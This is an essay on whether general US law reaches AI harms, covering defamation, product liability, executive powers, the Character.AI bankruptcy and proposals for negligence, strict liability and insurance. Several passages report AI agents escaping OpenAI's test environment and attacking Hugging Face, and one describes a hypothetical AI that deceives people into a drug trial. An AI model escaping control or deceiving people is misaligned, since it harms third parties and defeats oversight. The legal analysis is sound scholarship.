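Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience, replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the physical world or, online, the software. Laws often depend on architecture without anyone noticing. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is easy to obey. Website operators in the 1990s could not see their visitors, and checking ages was so costly that the Supreme Court struck down a similar restriction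 online in 1997.

Lessig also argued that people write software and can rewrite it, so a government can change the architecture as well as the law. Online age checks support his argument. They had become practical by 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to use them.

One way to find where existing law may fall short is to look for laws that depended on a practical limit that AI removes. Fraud statutes do not cap how many people a swindler may telephone in a day, because the swindler's time has always limited that. Bans on biological weapons have been easier to enforce because few people knew how to make them. If AI removes these limits, the laws will still cover the same crimes but may prevent far fewer of them.

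In 1996, Easterbrook accepted that cheaper copying might call for more prosecutors, but he saw no reason for it to change the substance of copyright law. More prosecutors would probably help with fraud, where each victim loses some money and the police can catch the swindler before he reaches everyone, but they would help much less with a weapon that someone needs to use only once.

### Old torts and new machines

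Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, has written the fullest recent defence of Easterbrook's position. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes AI cases that look new and finds an old rule for each. (He also argues that AI-specific statutes tend to do harm, which is a separate claim.)

Defamation law can apply to false statements generated by AI because it has never required a human author. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. A lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Meta's model falsely placed him at the riot in Washington on 6 January 2021. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone company faced liability because its directory turned a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", into "Get it in rear". Liability depends on who published the falsehood and whether they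 were at fault. By that test, an AI company is liable if it could have used a better design, or if it learns of a falsehood, has the chance to correct it and continues to publish it.

Most physical injuries also raise familiar legal questions. The manufacturer pays if a design flaw causes a self-driving car to crash, and the driver pays if the crash results from misusing a half-automated car. Liability is harder to assign when nobody can find the flaw. In one of Dickinson's examples, a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and hits another vehicle. The cause might be a programmer's decision, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between several systems. A victim who has to prove a specific mistake would probably lose.

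Dickinson replies that judges have several ways to deal with this. They can leave the loss with the person harmed and let people insure themselves. They can impose strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. Or they can presume carelessness in accidents that seldom happen without it, and make the defendant prove otherwise. English judges did this in 1863 after a barrel fell from a flour dealer's window onto a passer-by. In 2013 a US court let a claim about a suddenly accelerating Toyota go ahead, even though the plaintiff's expert could not say for certain which software bug was responsible.

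The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed another approach, which Dickinson also describes. An AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average of everyone doing the same task, human or machine. Suppose that human drivers cause 10 crashes per million miles and drive 90 per cent of the miles, while AI drivers cause 4 and drive the rest. The weighted average is then 9.4, so a system that causes 6 crashes passes. Once AI drives 90 per cent of the miles, the average falls to 4.6 and the same system fails. The standard rises as the technology improves without requiring a new statute, and juries don't need to examine how a neural network works.

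Dickinson argues convincingly that judges have the tools. But he lists several conflicting rules, and until a state's courts choose among them, neither manufacturers nor victims know which one applies. Strict liability for every injury caused by an AI system would also be a considerable change in the law, even if judges made it rather than the legislature.

Tort law also offers limited protection when many companies share a technology. Most US courts do not let a business recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. If a faulty model stopped card payments for a day, a shop that lost sales but suffered no property damage would have to rely on its contracts for compensation. All of Dickinson's defamation and injury cases also begin after someone has been harmed. They leave open whether the prospect of such lawsuits would deter a developer from risking a catastrophe.

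### Regulators who already have a rule

Consumer-protection law is broader than tort law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, most states have similar statutes, and officials do not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Dickinson applies these laws to "dark patterns", which are designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a countdown clock for a sale that never ends. The laws apply just as easily to a chatbot that falsely tells customers a sale is about to end.

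State officials are already using these laws. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June under the state's deceptive-practices statute. The state alleges that OpenAI launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, and that mass shootings, self-harm and addiction followed. Florida did not need an AI law to file the case, but it must still prove that ChatGPT contributed to those harms.

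The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, extends the argument to industries that have their own regulators. In 2024 the body that oversees US stockbrokers issued a notice about AI that created no new duties and referred firms to existing rules. Lawyers who cite AI-invented cases in their briefs face sanctions under ordinary rules of professional conduct. In both examples the person who uses the tool remains responsible for the work, so the choice of tool makes little difference.

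Cato also admits that general law can restrain AI too much, a point that defenders of general law often leave out. The US Department of Transportation has considered amending its rules to accommodate self-driving vehicles. Cato suggests regulatory "sandboxes", in which officials lift some rules for selected companies for a limited time, often with other conditions attached, and observe the results. Existing rules can block useful products as effectively as new ones, so a preference for general law is not always a preference for light regulation.

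Cato's examples work because brokers and lawyers were already supervised. A regulator can expel a broker and a state bar can expel a lawyer, but a US company that trains a frontier model holds no licence that anyone could revoke.

### What biotechnology shows

The United States once deliberately used old statutes to govern a feared new technology, genetic engineering. In 1986, the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, based on the principle that officials should judge a product by its properties, not by the process that created it. Congress passed no new statute and created no new agency. The FDA regulated genetically engineered foods and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture regulated plants that might be pests.

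In some ways this worked well. American farmers were growing engineered crops on a large scale within about ten years. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no sound evidence that eating them was riskier than eating conventional crops. This counts against predictions of disaster without a special biotechnology law, though it does not prove that the framework kept people safe, because the crops may have been harmless anyway.

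But the old statutes fitted some products badly. The Department of Agriculture's authority covered plant pests, so it could regulate an engineered plant if the developer had used a pest to make it, usually a soil bacterium that carries genes into plant cells. In 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over a weedkiller-resistant bluegrass, because the company had not used a plant pest to make it. The same grass made with the bacterium would have needed permission. The framework was meant to avoid treating products differently because of how they were made.

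Engineered animals were also hard to regulate under existing law. The FDA treated their added DNA as a veterinary drug, and it approved a fast-growing salmon in 2015, about 20 years after the company first approached it. Dividing authority among agencies caused problems too. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved StarLink corn only for uses such as animal feed, but in 2000 it turned up in taco shells. The Department of Agriculture rewrote its rules in 2020 to fix some of these problems, but a federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024.

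The 1986 precedent is weaker support for relying on general law than it first appears. Agencies could already keep new drugs and pesticides off the market until they had examined them, so for many products "existing law" meant strict regulation before sale. Medical devices that contain AI face similar regulation today, but no agency has to approve a general-purpose model before release, and such a model doesn't belong to any one product category.

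### What a president can do without Congress

The Institute for Law and AI's 2024 paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers whether the federal government could track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models without new legislation. The institute concluded that the government could not do all of this, but it identified statutes that could each do part of the job, five of which looked promising.

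The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president demand information from companies. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to make the developers of powerful models report on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act also lets a president require companies to fill government orders first and allocate scarce materials, so in theory officials could reserve AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions. LawAI considered this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the act to increase supplies of masks and ventilators, not to restrict access to a product. The government could also use the act against a developer's safety rules. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to invoke it to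 make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models.

Officials have used export controls on AI more than the other powers. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, and it can act quickly. In August 2022 it stopped Nvidia from selling certain chips to China with a letter that took effect immediately. When Nvidia designed new chips that fell just within the rules, the department restricted those as well.

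Export controls could also cover models. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before most of it applied. The controls also generally exempt anything a company has published, so a developer that would need a licence to send its model to one foreign customer can avoid the requirement by releasing the model publicly. Congress or the department could try to close this exemption, but courts in the 1990s found that similar limits on publishing encryption software violated free speech. LawAI thinks the case for restricting model weights is stronger, since no human can read them.

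The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency investigate or block transactions that involve foreigners. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the act that would require cloud-computing companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that might be training a dangerous model. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office a year later. The act does not cover an American company's sales to Americans. It also exempts "informational materials", and lawyers disagree about whether model weights count.

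A president can also attach conditions to federal contracts, and courts are lenient as long as the conditions have something to do with economical and efficient purchasing. The government could, for example, refuse to buy from any company that releases a frontier model without an outside review. A company could avoid this requirement by giving up its federal business, although LawAI thinks the government could also forbid its contractors to deal with companies that refuse the review. President Trump used this power for a different purpose in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

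Among existing powers in the United States, the FTC's power over unfair practices comes closest to covering the release of a model. The commission can act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Because the injury only has to be likely, the commission can act before anyone is harmed. Its settlements in data security and privacy cases have required outside audits, and some have forced companies to delete models trained on illegally collected data. LawAI thinks a series of such settlements could come to resemble a licensing system.

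So far the FTC has used its power to police ordinary deception, such as exaggerated claims about AI products, and to gather information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. LawAI saw little sign that the commission wanted a larger role, and cited commentators who call consumer law an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development.

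Of the five powers, only the FTC's could arguably be used to stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model to Americans, and nobody has tested that use in court. The others require a foreign party, a federal contract or a very aggressive reading of a wartime statute. They also depend on who is president, as the reporting rule showed. LawAI itself thinks presidents should almost never create a licensing system for an important technology without Congress.

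### Counting federal documents

Another way to look for gaps is to check which sectors and risks federal documents on AI cover. Hung and colleagues did this for 684 documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They used scores from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had rated how each document treated 14 economic sectors and 24 risks. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 meant a brief mention, and 3 meant the document described specific measures in some detail.

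| Sector or risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Centralisation of power | 21 | 1 |
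| Interactions between many AI agents | 9 | 1 |

The government's documents are mostly about government itself. Only 14 per cent of them mention finance, although the experts in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues gave that sector the highest possible vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks. Even among the documents that discuss AI fraud and scams, only a fifth mention finance. For each risk, at most half of the documents that raised it discussed it in detail.

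Hung and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves finance lacks adequate law. Their collection leaves out most general law, and American banks, insurers and hospitals operate under a great deal of it. The count combines enacted laws with proposals, some of which never became law, and gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. It also omits state laws such as California's SB 53.

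A low count of documents mentioning a risk matters more when general law also does little to address it. Only nine documents mention the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Almost no federal document had covered this possibility.

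California used general law to sue OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models during testing, misled the public about how closely it monitored them, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI admits that it has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit relies on the state's unfair-competition statute and the law of public nuisance, an old doctrine that officials use against dangers to a whole community, such as a polluting factory. California could bring this case without AI-specific documents, but only after the agents had escaped, and Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

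### Asking a judge to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked for much more under the same unfair-competition statute. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the request more precisely, as a ban on more capable systems and on AI that autonomously conducts or directs research into them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that by the next day no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

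If the nonprofits win, general law will turn out to contain the strongest power over AI that anyone has proposed. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a securities filing from the same week, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs add the Hugging Face attack and several later incidents as evidence that the companies cannot control the models they already have.

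California's statute is broad enough to make the suit a serious legal claim. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a judge can order a company to stop. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. This requirement is an obstacle for a campaign group, but in 2023 the state's supreme court let a doctors' association sue because it had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy.

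The claim itself is harder to prove because no statute makes it illegal to train a more capable model. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that doing so is "unfair". California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge who applied that test would have to weigh the same uncertain probabilities as a government deciding whether to act early, and then impose the answer on the world's leading AI companies.

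California judges can also decline this sort of case when the remedy would require them to do a regulator's job or settle complex economic policy. Here, a court would have to define "more capable", test each new model against that definition and check what the companies were doing in private, and trial courts have no engineers to do this. The companies can also point out that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53 and chose to require publication and reporting rather than a halt. The nonprofits could answer that requiring companies to publish safety plans does not permit them to endanger the public.

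The plaintiffs write that "No other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. That is roughly true of drugs and aircraft, mainly because legislatures passed statutes and gave regulators the staff to enforce them. The comparison therefore supports a new AI law at least as much as it supports the lawsuit.

A court has less to decide in Bonta's case. A judge can decide whether OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly in July, and order it to contain them properly, without deciding whether AI should advance at all. Courts have long issued similar orders against factories.

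### Which harms general law reaches

The ratings below are for the United States in December 2026 and leave out AI-specific laws such as SB 53. A rating of "Well" means that a victim or an official has a usable legal claim, though they may still lose.

| Harm | General law that applies | Reach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot publishes falsehoods about a named person | Defamation | Well | The law never required a human author |
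| A company uses AI to deceive customers | Fraud and consumer protection | Well | Officials need not prove intent under consumer law |
| A lawyer or broker relies on faulty AI output | Professional and financial rules | Well | The licence holder remains responsible |
| A self-driving car injures someone | Negligence and product liability | Well if someone can trace the fault, otherwise poorly | Courts have not settled who pays when nobody can |
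| A shared model fails and many businesses lose sales | Contract | Poorly | Tort law seldom covers purely financial losses |
| AI agents escape from a developer's tests and attack others | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Poorly | Officials learn of it late, and no court has ruled |
| A developer releases a model that could help make weapons | FTC Act, possibly export controls | Poorly | The FTC's power is untested, and publication avoids export controls |
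| A developer trains a more capable model that has not yet harmed anyone | None, unless the nonprofits win | Not at all | Training a model breaks no general law |
| Automation gradually removes jobs | None that forbids it | Not at all | Replacing workers with software is not in itself a legal wrong |

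## Can lawsuits after the fact prevent catastrophic harm?

American developers don't need a licence to train or release a frontier model, so the threat of lawsuits is one of the main legal pressures on them to be careful. How well it works depends on what victims must prove and how much a developer has to lose.

### What a victim must prove

Someone injured by an AI model could sue its developer on three main grounds.

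| Claim | What the victim must prove | Main weakness against a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | It is hard to show that more care would have prevented the harm |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the injury, however careful the developer was | Courts rarely add activities to the list, and seldom apply it to the seller of a dangerous thing |
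| Products liability | The developer sold or distributed a defective product, and the defect caused the injury | Courts have not settled whether software is a product |

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe three situations in which a negligence claim could plausibly succeed. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Or a developer releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

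The criminal's worm is the hardest of these cases, because another person's choice comes between the developer and the harm. Courts usually treat that choice as an "intervening cause", which frees the developer from liability if it could not have foreseen the choice. AI companies have warned about misuse for years, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But judges sometimes reject victims' claims for policy reasons. States have differed on whether to let victims of mass shootings sue gun manufacturers, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar differences over AI.

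The victim also has to connect the harm to a particular model. A woman whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. If she does, she still has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the theft. If the developer skipped a month of safety tests, for example, she has to show that the tests would have found the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace a decision through the inner workings of a model.

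Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. For example, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many judges presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In 1998 a US appeals court went further, holding that if carelessness makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

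Products liability is also becoming more useful to victims. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* cites Snap's "speed filter," which displayed how fast a user was travelling and led to serious car crashes. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, treating the company's chatbot as a product.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits filed after harm occurs with safety rules that apply beforehand. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He expected many activities to need both.

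Developers know much more about their models than officials do. An official writing a detailed rule might require the wrong test, whereas a developer that expects to pay for any harm can choose the precautions itself. This favours liability, but only if the developer understands the risk. Bengio and colleagues reported that the internal workings of these models remain poorly understood, so even developers may know too little to choose the right precautions.

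Lawsuits are likely when one person suffers a serious injury and knows who caused it. Ramakrishnan lists ten suits filed against OpenAI between August and December 2025 over suicides, killings and mental-health crises. Lawsuits are much less likely when the harm is spread thinly over many people. If AI-generated lies distort an election, no single voter can easily claim damages. Courts are also slow, and most claims settle, so judges seldom rule on what reasonable care means for a new technology.

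Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, since courts deal only with harms that happen, while regulators must also inspect careful companies. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites an estimate that the US tort system cost $443 billion in 2020, including compensation, or 2.1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). It compares this with an estimate of $1.9 trillion for federal regulation. The second figure covers everything from pollution to workplace safety, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI. Only a handful of developers work on frontier AI, and a regulator could probably inspect them for far less than one trial over a catastrophe would cost.

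### A $50 billion company and a $1 trillion harm

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay what a court might award against it. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that cut the chance to 0.5 per cent would save society an expected $5 billion a year (0.5 per cent of $1 trillion). But the developer can never pay more than $50 billion, so under strict liability the precaution would save it only an expected $250 million a year (0.5 per cent of $50 billion).

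If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, society would gain a net $4 billion a year and the developer would lose $750 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not take it. The gap widens as the possible harm grows. If the harm were $10 trillion, the precaution would be worth $50 billion a year to society but still only $250 million to the developer.

Real companies also have reputations to protect, and Ramakrishnan cites research in which bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the damages did. Managers could lose their careers and the value of their own shares. But these losses are limited too. If a $50 billion disaster would make a chief executive's shares worthless, a $1 trillion disaster would not increase the loss on those shares.

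The incentive also depends on the company's size. Alphabet, Google's parent, is worth trillions of dollars, so the threat of a $1 trillion judgment could give it most of the incentive that the $50 billion company lacks. The incentive is weakest for small developers, but a small developer that publishes its model's weights can make a dangerous model available to as many people as a large developer can.

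### What Character.AI's victims may recover

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, shows on a small scale how little money may be left for victims. The company filed on 12 October 2026, after families had sued it over suicides and self-harm by teenagers. The lawsuits were only part of its trouble. The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

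AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. In early December it accepted two bids, which it described in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A new company, Smirks and Pangs, offered just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) indicates that about a quarter of the larger bid is not cash.

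A judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves them and the debts are at the top of the range, the bids would cover about half of the debts. People with injury claims would probably get a smaller share, because bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders are normally paid first. They also could not easily pursue the new owner, because the company wants to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

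Nobody can yet say what each claimant will receive. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the company would treat the lawsuits. Some families had already reached settlements to which Google was a party (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). A victim may therefore depend more on a rich co-defendant or an insurer than on the company.

In 2024 Google paid Character.AI $2.7 billion to license its technology, but much of that money went to investors before the first family sued over a death. A company may have much less money when victims reach court than it had when it took the risk.

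### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many legal scholars want to replace negligence with a stricter rule for AI, but Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence. He argues that a general-purpose model can injure people in so many ways that only a general duty to take care can cover them all.

Products liability is too narrow because it applies only when a company sells or distributes a product. It would not cover harm caused by a thief who stole a model's weights from a careless developer, or by an outside tester who misused a copy. It also would not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI had not released them. Negligence could cover all three cases.

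General strict liability is too broad. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, the developer might make the model a worse teacher, although nearly all its users are honest. For the same reason, a developer might make a model refuse far too many questions about safe doses of medicine. Developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring the public, so making them pay for all the harm would make them too cautious. In a negligence case, the court can weigh the benefits against the risk.

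Ramakrishnan also rejects Diamantis's proposal to compare an AI system with the average of everyone doing the same task. If nearly all doctors use one diagnostic model, the average is mostly that model's own record, so the model will pass however bad it is. An AI assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down has no obvious comparison group.

Negligence may even produce more care than strict liability when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Under strict liability a bankrupt developer loses everything however careful it was, but under negligence it can escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety regimes. The last two columns below, calculated from his figures, add the cost of each regime to the expected harm.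 The first of these includes all of the harm, and the second includes only the part that the developer could pay for under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
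| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. If courts instead applied negligence and accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for that regime and owe no damages, which is cheaper than the basic regime at $60 million. Negligence would therefore double the developer's safety, as Ramakrishnan predicts.

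But if the courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would save money by choosing the basic regime and risking bankruptcy. In the $1 trillion example, a developer that could escape all liability by taking the precaution would save $500 million instead of $250 million, which is still only a tenth of the precaution's value to society. Negligence is the better rule here, but it can't make a company spend more on safety than it expects to lose from liability.

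### Two reforms

Ramakrishnan wants judges to change negligence law in two ways, one of which is to widen the developer's duty of care. Negligence law usually bars claims for purely financial loss and for most emotional distress, so if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot has sexual conversations with a child, the victim may have no negligence claim. Under the proposed duty, developers would have to take reasonable care not to release models that would do things that are crimes or intentional torts when a person does them.

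Ramakrishnan considered a simpler duty to avoid causing severe distress, but it would go too far. It would have let some users sue OpenAI over the grief they felt when it withdrew an old version of ChatGPT. The narrower duty would protect the child without giving those users a claim. He thinks judges could justify this duty partly because many developers have already promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour.

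The other reform would make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, the family would not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. The malfunction would be enough evidence of carelessness to get the case to a jury, much as English judges inferred carelessness from the falling flour barrel. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. This would help because most of the experts who could testify about frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access.

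Both reforms make it more likely that a victim will sue and win. Neither gives a developer more money to pay with.

### Why liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of a lawsuit can make developers less willing to look for danger. If a developer tests its model and finds a dangerous ability, a future plaintiff could use the results to help prove that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that it knew could expose the company to punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation as punishment. Careful testing also helps the company's defence, but its lawyers may still prefer not to have the results.

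The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. A developer can keep records of what customers do with a model on its servers, but if it publishes the weights, a victim may never be able to prove which model an attacker used. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by choosing the more dangerous form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a jury might find the release itself careless, but under strict liability the court would consider only whether the model caused the harm.

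Makers of drugs and chemicals have similar incentives, but regulators can require them to run tests and report the results. With frontier AI, society depends on the companies themselves to discover the risks. Developers are best placed to learn about the dangers, but the law may give them a reason not to, which undoes much of the advantage that Shavell's test of knowledge gives to liability.

A company in trouble may also become more reckless. Suppose a developer has already caused more harm than it can pay for, and the case will take three years to reach judgment. It has little left to lose, so it might rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

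Legislatures could reduce these problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not employ independent investigators. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe. But he doubts any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent parties checking that they do. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI because detailed regulation seemed premature, but he now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

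### Strict liability and near misses

Weil disagrees with Ramakrishnan about negligence, arguing that courts usually ask whether a company took the right precautions and seldom whether it should have carried on the activity at all. If a model does something dangerous that current science could neither predict nor prevent, the victim can't point to a precaution the developer missed and so loses a negligence case, but strict liability would still make the developer pay.

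Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. He also doubts that many juries would sympathise with a developer that said it had no way of making its model safe. His argument seems right for a company that knew the danger was large. It is less reassuring if the company had reason to think the danger was small, because releasing the model might then have been reasonable.

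Weil proposes subsidising useful AI separately to address the loss of public benefits. Ramakrishnan thinks a general subsidy would not help much. A developer with a large grant would still lose money each time its model answered a risky question, so it would still make the model refuse.

Weil's most original proposal is for harms so large that no one could pay the damages. He would have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, where developers can still pay, to charge them for the risk of such a catastrophe. A commentary from LawAI gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it tricks or pressures people into taking part, and some fall ill. The harm is limited, but a more capable system equally willing to deceive people could have done far worse. The court would make the developer pay for that larger risk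 as well as for the illnesses.

In the $1 trillion example, the precaution is worth $5 billion a year to society, so punitive damages would have to supply the missing $4.75 billion of incentive. If the precaution halves the number of near misses as well as the chance of catastrophe, and near misses would otherwise happen once a year, each would have to cost the developer $9.5 billion. If they would otherwise happen once in five years, the figure would be $47.5 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. At once in ten years, it would be $95 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay.

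The proposal therefore works only for dangers with frequent warning signs. A model that deceives people may well do so repeatedly before it causes a disaster, but a terrorist might need to use a model only once. The proposal also faces a constitutional problem, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. An award of $9.5 billion for a near miss that did $100 million of damage would be 95 times the damage.

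On Shavell's tests, Weil's approach makes victims more likely to sue and win, and it partly solves the problem of ability to pay. It does less well on knowledge, because a developer that might owe billions for a near miss has a strong reason to conceal one as well as to prevent it.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to buy insurance, as most US states require drivers to do. Suppose the developer in the $1 trillion example has to buy $200 billion of coverage. If the insurer can see that the developer has taken the precaution, it can reduce the yearly premium by $1 billion. The developer also saves $250 million directly, so the precaution is now worth $1.25 billion to it. Since the precaution costs $1 billion, the developer will now adopt it, when it would otherwise have refused.

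If an insurer cannot tell whether a developer has taken a precaution, the premium is the same either way, and insurance gives the developer no added reason to take it. Insurers therefore need inspectors who understand frontier models, and would have to hire them from the same small group of experts as everyone else. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base premiums.

Anthropic has warned investors about the limits of the insurance industry, so it is doubtful that anyone would sell the policy. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident that exceeds it, but the two together cover only about $16 billion. Insurance would help most with disasters that cause a few billion dollars in damage. Victims would have more reason to sue because they could count on payment, though they would still have to prove which model had harmed them.

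### Leaving it to ordinary tort law

Other writers think tort law needs little help. City Journal's *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, describes the traditional system as well equipped for this century's problems. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, accepts that AI's opacity makes it harder to link an injury to a human decision, but shares Dickinson's confidence that judges can adapt old doctrines to new technologies. Policy analyst Adam Thierer, whose work Reason describes, makes a similar case for the common law.

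Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts would also be harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, because there are hundreds of judges and juries across 50 states. They still see tort law as a supplement to regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one.

Some critics of regulation also object to lawsuits. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, criticises suits against AI companies over teenagers' suicides as part of a slow and inefficient system, and fears that vague theories of harm will delay better products. If the institute is right, ordinary tort law costs more to administer than its defenders assume.

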